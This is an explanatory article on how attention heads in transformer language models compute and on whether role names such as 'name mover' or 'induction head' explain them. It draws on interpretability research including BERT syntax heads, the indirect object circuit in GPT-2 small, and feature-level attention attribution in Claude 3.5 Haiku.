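# What attention heads in language models compute, and whether naming their roles explains them

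## How an attention head works

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It moves information between positions in a text. At each position, a head scores the current and earlier positions for relevance, forms a weighted mix of information from them, and adds the result to the vector of numbers the model keeps for the current position. Models contain many heads. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced web pages for more than 36,000 heads from 37 models, an average of nearly a thousand per model.

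Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, often name a head after the job it appears to do. A "previous-token head", for instance, gives most of its attention weight to the token just before the current one. Such a name describes the head's behaviour but not the arithmetic behind it, which is short enough to write out in full.

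### Tokens, the residual stream and the layers

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which introduced much of the terminology below, uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A less common word such as "Ralph" can be a single token when it follows a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", when it doesn't. Training adjusts the model's weights so that, at every position, the model assigns a high probability to the next token.

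An embedding table supplies a starting vector for each token. Each position then has a running vector, the residual stream, with a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its input ("reads" from the stream), then adds its output back in ("writes" to the stream). After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary entry. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

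Since layers only add to the stream, the final vector at a position is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP layer. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) split each logit into contributions from these same components, so a researcher can measure how much a given head added directly to the score of a given word. The split leaves out indirect effects, where a head changes the input of a later layer and that layer changes the score.

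Attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers alternate through the model. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and its output is the sum of their outputs. An MLP layer computes $W_{\text{out}}\,g(W_{\text{in}}x)$ separately at each position, where $x$ is the residual-stream vector at that position and $g$ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The outputs of $g$ are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but only attention heads can move information from one position to another.

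### The head equation

Let $x_s$ stand for the residual-stream vector at position $s$. The output of one head at position $t$ is

$$\text{out}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

The matrix $W_V$ maps each source vector down to a short "value" vector, and the matrix $W_O$ maps the value back up to the full width of the stream. $A_{t,s}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$. The condition $s \le t$ keeps later positions out of the sum, since those are the tokens the model has to predict. The weights together form the head's attention pattern, and researchers say that the head "attends to" a position that receives a large weight.

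A second pair of matrices produces the weights:

$$\text{score}_{t,s} = \frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{t,s} = \frac{e^{\text{score}_{t,s}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{\text{score}_{t,r}}}$$

Here $W_Q x_t$ is the query of the current position, $W_K x_s$ is the key of the source position, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each vector. The right-hand formula is softmax again, which makes every weight positive and the weights sum to one. The exponential also turns modest differences in score into large differences in weight, so a position that scores 2 points higher than another gets about 7.4 times its weight.

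Elhage and colleagues group the four matrices into two units. The QK circuit, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what it writes as a result. The two circuits apply different matrices to the same source vector, so a head can select a position for one property and carry over another.

The separation can cause errors. Suppose a head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raises the probability of "mind" and "bay" when it does. That helps with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But the OV circuit's effect depends only on the source token, here "keep", so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights of small models with a single attention layer.

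In a small example, a head's queries, keys and values are single numbers, so $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ is 1 and dividing by it changes nothing. The query at the current position is 2. The three visible positions have keys 1, 0 and 2, and values 10, 20 and 30.

| Position | Key | Value | Score (2 × key) | Exponential of score | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
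| 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 30 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.87 | 26.0 |

The exponentials add up to about 63, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output is about 27.5, close to the value at the third position because that position's key matches the query best.

With the three weights fixed, the output is a linear function of the values. Doubling all the values doubles the output, to about 55, and adding 10 to the third value adds about 8.7 to the output, whatever the other two values are. The output is not linear in the query. If the query doubles from 2 to 4, the scores become 4, 0 and 8, the third weight rises to 0.98, and the output rises only from 27.5 to 29.6. No query can raise the output above 30, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

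Once its attention pattern is fixed, a head of any size is a linear function of the vectors it reads. Its only nonlinearity is in computing the pattern. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment in which a researcher runs a model twice, recording all the attention patterns on the first run and reusing them on the second. In a transformer without MLP layers, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

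In real models, a step called layer normalisation rescales the vector by its own spread before a layer reads it from the stream, so a strictly linear account has to hold that scale fixed as well as the attention pattern. The MLP layers are still nonlinear. The linear function also applies to only one text, since a different text produces different patterns. When the pattern is free to vary, the attention weights depend on the same vectors that they multiply, so a head could form products of its inputs.

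### Rank and composition

The value vector is much shorter than the residual stream, often 64 or 128 numbers. Most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues trained had 12 heads per layer, 64 dimensions per head, and a 768-dimensional residual stream. The OV circuit of such a head is a 768 × 768 matrix with almost 590,000 entries, but everything it transmits passes through a value vector of 64 numbers. Its rank, the number of independent directions it can read or write, is therefore at most 64, and at least 704 dimensions of the source vector have no effect on what the head writes. The QK circuit has the same limit, so the score depends on at most 64 directions at the query position and 64 at the key position. The head in the worked example has rank one.

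Low rank lets many heads share one residual stream, since each can use its own small set of directions without disturbing the others. Yet 64 directions are still a lot to interpret. A neuron in an MLP layer writes along a single direction, so one number describes how active it is on a given token. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that no single number summarizes a head in this way, and that a head can write unrelated information to directions that later layers can tell apart.

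Heads in later layers can also use the output of earlier heads, which researchers call composition. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's query, and in K-composition, it enters the key. Both change where the later head attends. In V-composition, the output enters the value, which changes what the later head moves. Two heads linked by V-composition act like one "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose OV circuit is the product of their OV circuits.

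Elhage and colleagues estimate the strength of a link from the weights alone. For K-composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, they compute

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}$$

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A high value means that the later head is sensitive to the directions in which the earlier one writes. It does not show that the two interact on any particular text.

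Previous-token heads are the standard example of K-composition. In the notation of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), such a head turns X, a property of one token, into prev(X), which records at the next position that the preceding token had that property. A later head can then search for positions by what came before them. Induction heads do this when they copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

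Luger and colleagues found a stranger example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended strongly from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written information about Zambia at the position of the "a". The later head's QK circuit responded to that information in combination with a different country. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. A map of which words attend to which would have suggested that the later head was responding to the word "a" itself.

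### Tools for finding out what a head does

Early work on heads relied on attention maps. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how the field moved from visualising attention to intervening on heads and measuring the effects.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a head's output to see what changes. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish between replacing the output with zeros, with its average over a dataset, and with the head's output on a different input. The average is usually a better replacement than zero, because zero has no special meaning inside the model and may never occur there. Ablation can understate a head's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe "backup" heads that become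 active when another head fails, and cite a measurement in which such heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

Activation patching is more selective. To find where a model handles the identity of a landmark, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest running the model on "The Louvre is in" and saving its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one component's activation with the saved one, and checks how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Everything the two prompts share (the language, the grammar, the fact that a place name comes next) stays constant, so the method isolates the components that depend on the landmark. A variant, path patching, changes only what one component receives from another.

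Patching activations from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose an answer requires both head A and head B. Restoring only A in the corrupted run doesn't restore the answer, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either head in the clean run breaks it. If either head alone is enough, restoring one fixes the answer, and corrupting one doesn't break it.

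A patching result also applies only to the kind of prompts used in the experiment, and it depends on technical choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt can lead to different interpretations. *Position* (2026), a paper on unstated assumptions in the field, adds that conclusions from patching usually depend on the assumption that the components under study account for every causal pathway and that the patch itself does not activate a dormant one.

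Researchers can look for information in a model without intervening by training a linear probe, a small linear model that predicts some quantity, such as a length or a count, from the model's internal vectors. For a continuous quantity, they usually measure the probe's success by its $R^2$ on examples not used to train it. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for a particle physics transformer. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A high score shows that a linear model can read the information from the vectors, but not that the model being studied uses it.

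Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors, such as a head's queries over thousands of texts, varies most. Plotting the vectors along those directions can reveal clusters or curves. Luger and colleagues use PCA to generate hypotheses, not to test them. A direction with high variance may have no effect on the attention score, and a distinction that does affect the score may lie in directions the plot leaves out.

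Neither method says in advance which properties to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find them automatically. The difficulty they address is that networks seem to represent many more properties than they have dimensions, by giving each property a direction that overlaps with others. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation $x$ as a longer list of numbers $h$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

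$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$, where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries of $h$ at once. Each entry of $h$ has its own direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Researchers call a direction a feature when it corresponds to something a person can recognise.

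Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the best-known case, a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images. When researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which is evidence that the feature affects behaviour rather than just correlating with it. However, Cirillo and colleagues note that the autoencoder may not learn a feature for the concept a researcher wants to study.

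Features also provide a way to take a single attention score apart. If the stream at the query position is roughly a sum of features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the stream at the key position is a sum of features $f_j$ with strengths $b_j$, then the score (before division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$) is

$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; f_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, f_j$$

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call this QK attribution and rank the pairs by size. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku on a text that mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". The heads that retrieved "Sue" matched "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key. Separately, they matched "name of an aunt or uncle" on both sides. The two pairs contributed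 independently, so this behaviour used at least two of the QK circuit's available dimensions.

The corresponding calculation for the OV circuit multiplies the attention weight by $a_s a_t\, v_t^{\top} W_O W_V v_s$, where $v_s$ is a feature at the source, $v_t$ is a feature at the destination, and $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their strengths. The result is the head's contribution to the link between the two features.

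QK attribution explains attention scores but does not directly explain attention weights. Softmax computes each weight from all the scores, so a head may attend to one word mainly because every other word scored poorly, and Kamath and colleagues still had to look for such cases by hand. Many recent models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so part of the score comes from the distance between two words, which no feature in the residual stream represents.

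## What a role name says about a head

Much of the early work on naming heads concerned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so its heads can attend to words on both sides. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested how well each of the 144 heads in the base-sized version picked out grammatically related words. For each word in a set of annotated newspaper sentences, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of the first word's grammatical partner.

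One head matched direct objects to their verbs ("cake" to "baked" in "she baked the cake") with 86.8% accuracy, while always guessing the word two places to the left scored 40.0%. Another head matched determiners such as "the" to their nouns 94.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for always guessing the best fixed position. A third linked mentions of the same person or thing, picking a correct earlier mention in 65% of cases, close to the 69% scored by a small rule-based program.

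For other relations, a rule based only on position did nearly as well as the best head. The best head for compound nouns scored 70.4%, and always guessing the next word scored 70.2%, so the head could be called either a "compound-noun head" or a "next-word head". No single head did well at grammar as a whole. The best one found 34.5% of all grammatical links, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word. A classifier that combined the attention maps of all the heads with information about the words themselves found 77%.

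In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019), Htut, Phang and colleagues ran a similar test on larger versions of BERT and on RoBERTa, which has the same design but more training. They also checked whether a single head could parse a whole sentence, by building the tree with the largest total attention weight. They again found specialist heads, including one that reached 86.4% on direct objects. But the best whole-sentence trees were only slightly better than a tree that links each word to the next, even though the method started from the correct root word. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of this literature, mentions a hypothesis that even a single relation, such as the direct object, depends on several heads together.

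*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) added evidence from removing heads. The researchers studied translation models and named heads in the part that reads the source sentence. They called a head "positional" if its largest weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time, and "syntactic" if it identified some grammatical relation at least 10% better than the best guess based on position. They then continued training with a penalty on the number of active heads. The English–Russian model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard translation score, when 38 of the 48 heads were gone, and the heads with recognisable roles were removed last. When few heads remained, positional heads began to track syntax as well.

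### The dispute over attention as explanation

Most of these names came from attention maps, and in the same year researchers began to dispute how much such maps explain. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text classifiers that applied a single attention step to the output of a recurrent network, an older design that reads text word by word. They reasoned that if attention weights explain the classifier's output, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should change that output.

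Neither expectation held consistently. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a measure of how strongly the output responds to each word averaged about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction within 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", with the same prediction. When the task was detecting diabetes in medical notes, however, changing the weights on positive cases did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few highly informative words decide those cases.

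Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search altered the attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights. They first made all the weights equal, which barely reduced accuracy on two news datasets. The classifier did not need learned attention there, so those datasets could not settle whether attention explains its predictions. They also retrained the classifier from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary with the starting point alone.

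Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained rival models to copy the original's predictions while attending differently. This worked, though the rivals' attention weights could not differ from the original's as much as those Jain and Wallace's search had found. In the last test, they gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processed every word in isolation. On movie reviews, it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with a rival's. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter that the rival's weights lacked.

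The two sets of results are compatible, because attention weights can be informative about a model's behaviour even when other weights would produce the same behaviour. Wiegreffe and Pinter separate plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which match how the model reached its output. They accept that the existence of such alternatives is a warning to anyone who wants a faithful explanation. The measurements come from one attention step in a small classifier, so they do not carry over directly to a transformer with hundreds of heads. Kadem and Zheng say the dispute helped push researchers towards ablation.

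### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues named heads mainly by intervening on them. They studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 heads, on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The expected next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, and the indirect object's score was 3.56 logits higher on average.

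The researchers worked backwards from the logits with path patching. They replaced what one head passes to a given destination with its activations on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the gap between the two names shrank. This led them to a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Its main route has three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position. Two induction heads, with help from previous-token heads, supply the same information by another route.
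2. At the last word, S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass on what they find there. Their output enters the queries of later heads, which is a case of Q-composition.
3. Also at the last word, name-mover heads attend to the earlier names and copy them to the output. Because of the inhibition, they favour "Mary", which receives an average weight of 0.59.

The S-inhibition heads write two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues built inputs in which the two signals conflicted and found that the position signal had the larger effect. Together, the signals accounted for the whole difference in the name movers' attention to the two names.

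To check that name movers copy names, the researchers bypassed attention. They took the residual-stream vector at a name, multiplied it by a head's OV circuit and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was there more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0), and less than 20% of the time for an average head.

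The circuit is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average, 87% of the logit gap between the names remained. They then removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should affect both equally if nothing is missing. The effects were similar for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But a deliberate search found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 logits, almost as much as the original gap. The analysis also did not cover the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task when every MLP layer after the first is knocked out.

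### Where a head looks and what it writes

Path patching also found two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, that attend to the same names as the name movers but lower those names' scores. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they keep the model from being overconfident. The two kinds of head look alike on an attention map because the map doesn't show the OV circuit, whose output can raise or lower a word's score.

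A similar split appeared among "function-vector heads", which pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some support the correct answer and others suppress it.

A large attention weight can also have almost no effect. Clark and colleagues found that BERT's direct-object head attends mostly to a separator token when the current word is not a noun. Changing the weight on separators in BERT's middle and later layers made little difference to the predictions, so Clark and colleagues suggest that heads attend there when they have nothing to contribute. Researchers now call such a token an attention sink. Because a large weight can have so little effect, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector before it classifies a head.

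### Catalogues of head types

More recent catalogues cover many more roles. In *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) sort heads in models such as GPT and LLaMA into four stages taken from accounts of human problem-solving: recalling knowledge, identifying what matters in the context, reasoning, and preparing the answer. They leave out BERT because they consider many of the conclusions about it outdated. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) looks for heads that serve eight "cognitive functions", including retrieval and mathematics. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fewer than 7% of heads passed even a low threshold of importance for these functions.

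Role names are not standardised. *Geometric Analysis* calls a head a "retriever" if its largest contribution usually comes from the current token, while other work uses "retrieval head" for one that fetches information from elsewhere in the context. A head's label can also depend on the cut-off used. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) labels heads by their attention statistics on one task, and halving or doubling its thresholds changed between 7% and 35% of the labels.

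AI systems can now assign role names. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, that designs experiments on each head and proposes a role for it. On six published circuits, its answers often matched the roles that human researchers had assigned. However, when Claude was asked about the indirect object circuit without being allowed to run experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. Agreement on that circuit is therefore weak evidence that the roles are correct.

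### Two ways to describe a name mover

A role description names a head by the job it does in some behaviour. For L9H9, it might be "copies the indirect object to the output". A computational description states how the head's output follows from its inputs, precisely enough to predict new cases. For the same head, it would start from the amount that the head adds to the logit of a name $N$ at the last position $t$:

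$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\; u_N^{\top} W_O W_V\, x_s$$

Here $u_N$ is the unembedding vector for $N$, and the formula ignores layer normalisation. The description then needs two rules. The rule for the OV part is, roughly, that the product is large when the token at $s$ is $N$ and small otherwise. The rule for the weights is that a name gets less weight if the query marks that name or its position as repeated.

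Suppose the head's full attention to a name adds 5 to that name's logit and nothing to any other logit. With a weight of 0.6 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", the head adds 3 to "Mary" and 0.5 to "John". If an intervention removes the inhibition and both names get 0.35, the head adds 1.75 to each. The role description doesn't cover this case, because the head still copies names but no longer picks out the indirect object.

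Much of this description of the computation comes from Wang and colleagues. Their copying test supports the rule for the OV part, and their work on the two inhibition signals supports the rule for the weights. They did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, so the account of the name mover's query is incomplete.

### Four claims behind a name

A name like "name mover" can stand for any of four claims:

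1. The head does this job in the behaviour that the researchers tested.
2. The job covers what the head does on ordinary text.
3. This head does the job, as opposed to a group of heads.
4. The name predicts what the head will do in new cases.

Ablation and patching can establish that a head does a job in the tested behaviour, and the evidence for the name movers is strong. But a label based on attention can fail even within the tested behaviour. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) assigned three roles to heads in four models. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the heads could be sorted into these roles, but ablating enough heads of any one role reduced accuracy to about the same level. The labels described different attention patterns but did not identify different contributions.

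Success on the tested behaviour does not settle the other claims, partly because a narrow set of prompts cannot distinguish between similar roles. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates. In every one, the indirect object is also the only name that occurs once and the only name that is not the subject of the last clause. "Copies the indirect object", "copies the unrepeated name" and "copies whichever name has not been inhibited" therefore all describe the same behaviour on those sentences. Patching between them can show that a head matters, but not which description is right.

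The head also produces an output on the many passages of ordinary text that have no indirect object. Earlier work had called one head in Pythia-160M, a small model, a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 samples of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, excluding attention sinks, into twelve operations according to which token it landed on. For the median head, the most common operation received less than a quarter of the attention. This is evidence against simple names based on position or matching tokens, but weaker evidence against more abstract names, since a head with one abstract job might attend to many kinds of token. Luger and colleagues give a possible example, a head first identified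 by its part in answering multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, but most seemed to involve a broader job, finding relevant content to repeat. Other heads have several unrelated jobs.

A name that fits a head in general can also be misleading about what the head does in a particular task. Induction heads usually copy tokens, but in the indirect object circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John".

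Whether a job belongs to one head depends on what the other heads would do without it. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, they expected the circuit to fail, but the gap between the names shrank by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They examined what eight of these "backup name movers" do in the intact model. Four already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and two favoured the subject. So although L9H9 moves names in the intact model, the model doesn't need it to move them. Heads that are active at the same time can also split a job.

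Testing the fourth claim requires inputs for which the competing descriptions make different predictions. Wang and colleagues wrote some by repeating the indirect object as well, for instance by inserting a sentence about Mary's good day before the one in which John gives away the milk. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, this should make it choose the subject by mistake more often. As this general account of the circuit predicted, the share of cases in which the model ranked the subject above the indirect object rose from 0.7% to 23%. Adding an extra mention of the subject instead lowered the share to 0.4%, so the longer text did not cause the rise. The name "S-inhibition head" fit the results less well, because on these sentences the heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as to the subject.

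*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) applied a similar test to heads that seemed to work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. Heads in two models, one with 14 million parameters and one with 410 million, had been given the same name based on the original sentences. When the paper changed the word's position or part of speech, the larger model's heads were much more robust to the changes. The paper suggests that the smaller model's heads may perform some simpler operation that happens to help with ambiguous words.

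### The case for role names

Role names are still useful because they summarize a great deal. Wang and colleagues sorted 26 heads into seven groups and reduced the main route through them to finding the names, discarding the repeated one, and outputting the other. The heads' 26 pairs of QK and OV matrices contain more information, but nobody could read that procedure directly from them. The test with two repeated names came from the procedure, although the researchers concede that someone could have thought of it without knowing the circuit.

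A role name can also be true as a description of a head's function. Two heads may do the same job with different weights, and a description of either head's weights would then leave out what they share. Haklay and colleagues tested this by swapping the QK circuits of two heads, then separately their OV circuits, and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Swapping L10H0 with another name mover generally changed the predictions less than swapping it with a head from a different group.

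Across five published circuits, they scored how well the human-assigned groups matched these measurements, from −1 to 1. A positive score means that heads resemble their own group more than the nearest other group. The published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18, so the roles correspond to real but loose similarities. The exchanges used only prompts from each circuit's own task, so they support the claim for the tested behaviour but not for ordinary text.

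Some names have also had practical uses. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which masking the 50 most influential retrieval heads cut performance by up to 50% on tasks that need step-by-step reasoning. Other researchers then used the label to decide which heads' stored keys and values a model can compress to save memory. For that purpose, retrieval has to be an important part of what those heads do, but not all of it.

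## Heads that copy and heads that transform what they copy

Researchers have worked out both where a few kinds of head attend and what they do with the information there. The best known are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. This is usually written as [A][B] … [A] → [B], where each letter stands for a token.

### Literal induction

Suppose a text has mentioned Michael Jordan and has now reached "Michael" again. Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Jordan":

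1. At the first "Jordan", a previous-token head attends to "Michael" and writes prev(Michael), a record of the preceding token.
2. At the second "Michael", the induction head computes its query from the current token. Its keys depend on what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the key at "Jordan".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Jordan", which raises the logit of that token.

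Without the first step, the query would match the earlier "Michael", and the head would copy "Michael" instead. An induction head therefore needs another head in an earlier layer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that one-layer models never develop induction heads.

Two expressions describe what the weights have to do. Let $e_A$ be the vector for token $A$ and $u_C$ the unembedding vector for token $C$, and let the numbers 1 and 2 mark the previous-token head and the induction head:

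$$e_{A'}^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, e_A \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_C^{\top}\, W_{OV}^{(2)}\, e_B$$

The first expression is the part of the attention score that compares the current token $A'$ with the token $A$ just before the source position. It must be large when the two are the same and small otherwise. The second is the amount that full attention to $B$ adds to the logit of $C$, and it must be large when $C$ is $B$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each expression defines a table of 2.5 billion numbers, but one short rule, that the entries on the diagonal are large, describes both tables.

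The head applies the same rule to every token, so it does not need to have learned that "Jordan" often follows "Michael". In a text about Michael Jackson, it would predict "Jackson". Beckmann and Queloz therefore describe this as a general procedure.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the attended token's logit. Random tokens make the test hard because ordinary word statistics don't help. But a head can pass without anyone having checked the three steps above. The paper uses a behavioural definition because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLP layers.

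The paper also argues that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. For small models without MLP layers, the evidence comes from ablations and an analysis of the weights. For large models, the evidence is mostly a correlation in time. Induction heads appear early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the models become much better at using context in the same period.

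The later paper *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives causal evidence from an ablation on one artificial task. Setting all induction heads to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting the tokens. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

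The three steps describe a head that puts all its attention on one position. Often the current token has occurred several times, and the head spreads its attention over the tokens that came right after each occurrence. Suppose A has occurred four times, followed by B three times and by C once. If the head attends equally to those four positions, the average is three quarters B and one quarter C, which matches how often each token followed A.

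*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that the same circuit, although its head only copies, can also smooth these frequencies into probability estimates, as older statistical language models did. The head can do this by giving some attention to the token that marks the start of every text, which in effect adds the same number of imaginary occurrences to each count. In a vocabulary of four tokens, one imaginary occurrence of each would change the estimates to 50% for B, 25% for C and 12.5% for each of the two tokens that had never followed A.

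### Matching on meaning or sound

Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in the early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. Some match a word with its translation or opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

One such head responds to rhyme. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", the head attended from the end of "gleam" to the newline after "dream". Literal induction cannot explain this, because "gleam" had not occurred before. The top pair in the QK attribution was a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a newline after an "ee" sound. In literal induction, the query feature would be "the current token is X" and the key feature would be "the token after X".

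The OV circuit worked as it does in literal induction. Its largest contribution linked a feature for "the current token is a newline" to a feature for "say a newline". A newline is a reasonable prediction because a rhyming word probably ends its line. The abstract part of the computation was therefore all in the QK circuit. However, the evidence for the rhyme rule is an attribution for one pair of positions, not an intervention.

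Kamath and colleagues did intervene on an abstract match in the same model, the match between names of aunts and uncles. Their prompt mentioned an Aunt Sally and ended with the word "Aunt". When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature only from the keys of the heads that retrieved the name, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads otherwise compensate.

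The earlier step also depended on the content of the tokens, which the name "previous-token head" does not suggest. The heads that wrote "the last token was Aunt" at "Sally" attended to "Aunt" mainly because a "first name" feature in the query matched a feature for titles that precede names. The analysis left out position, so it does not show how much the distance between the two words mattered.

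### Copying a word's meaning

A word can span several tokens, so copying one token at a time differs from copying whole words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word at once. They call these concept induction heads and studied them in four models with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

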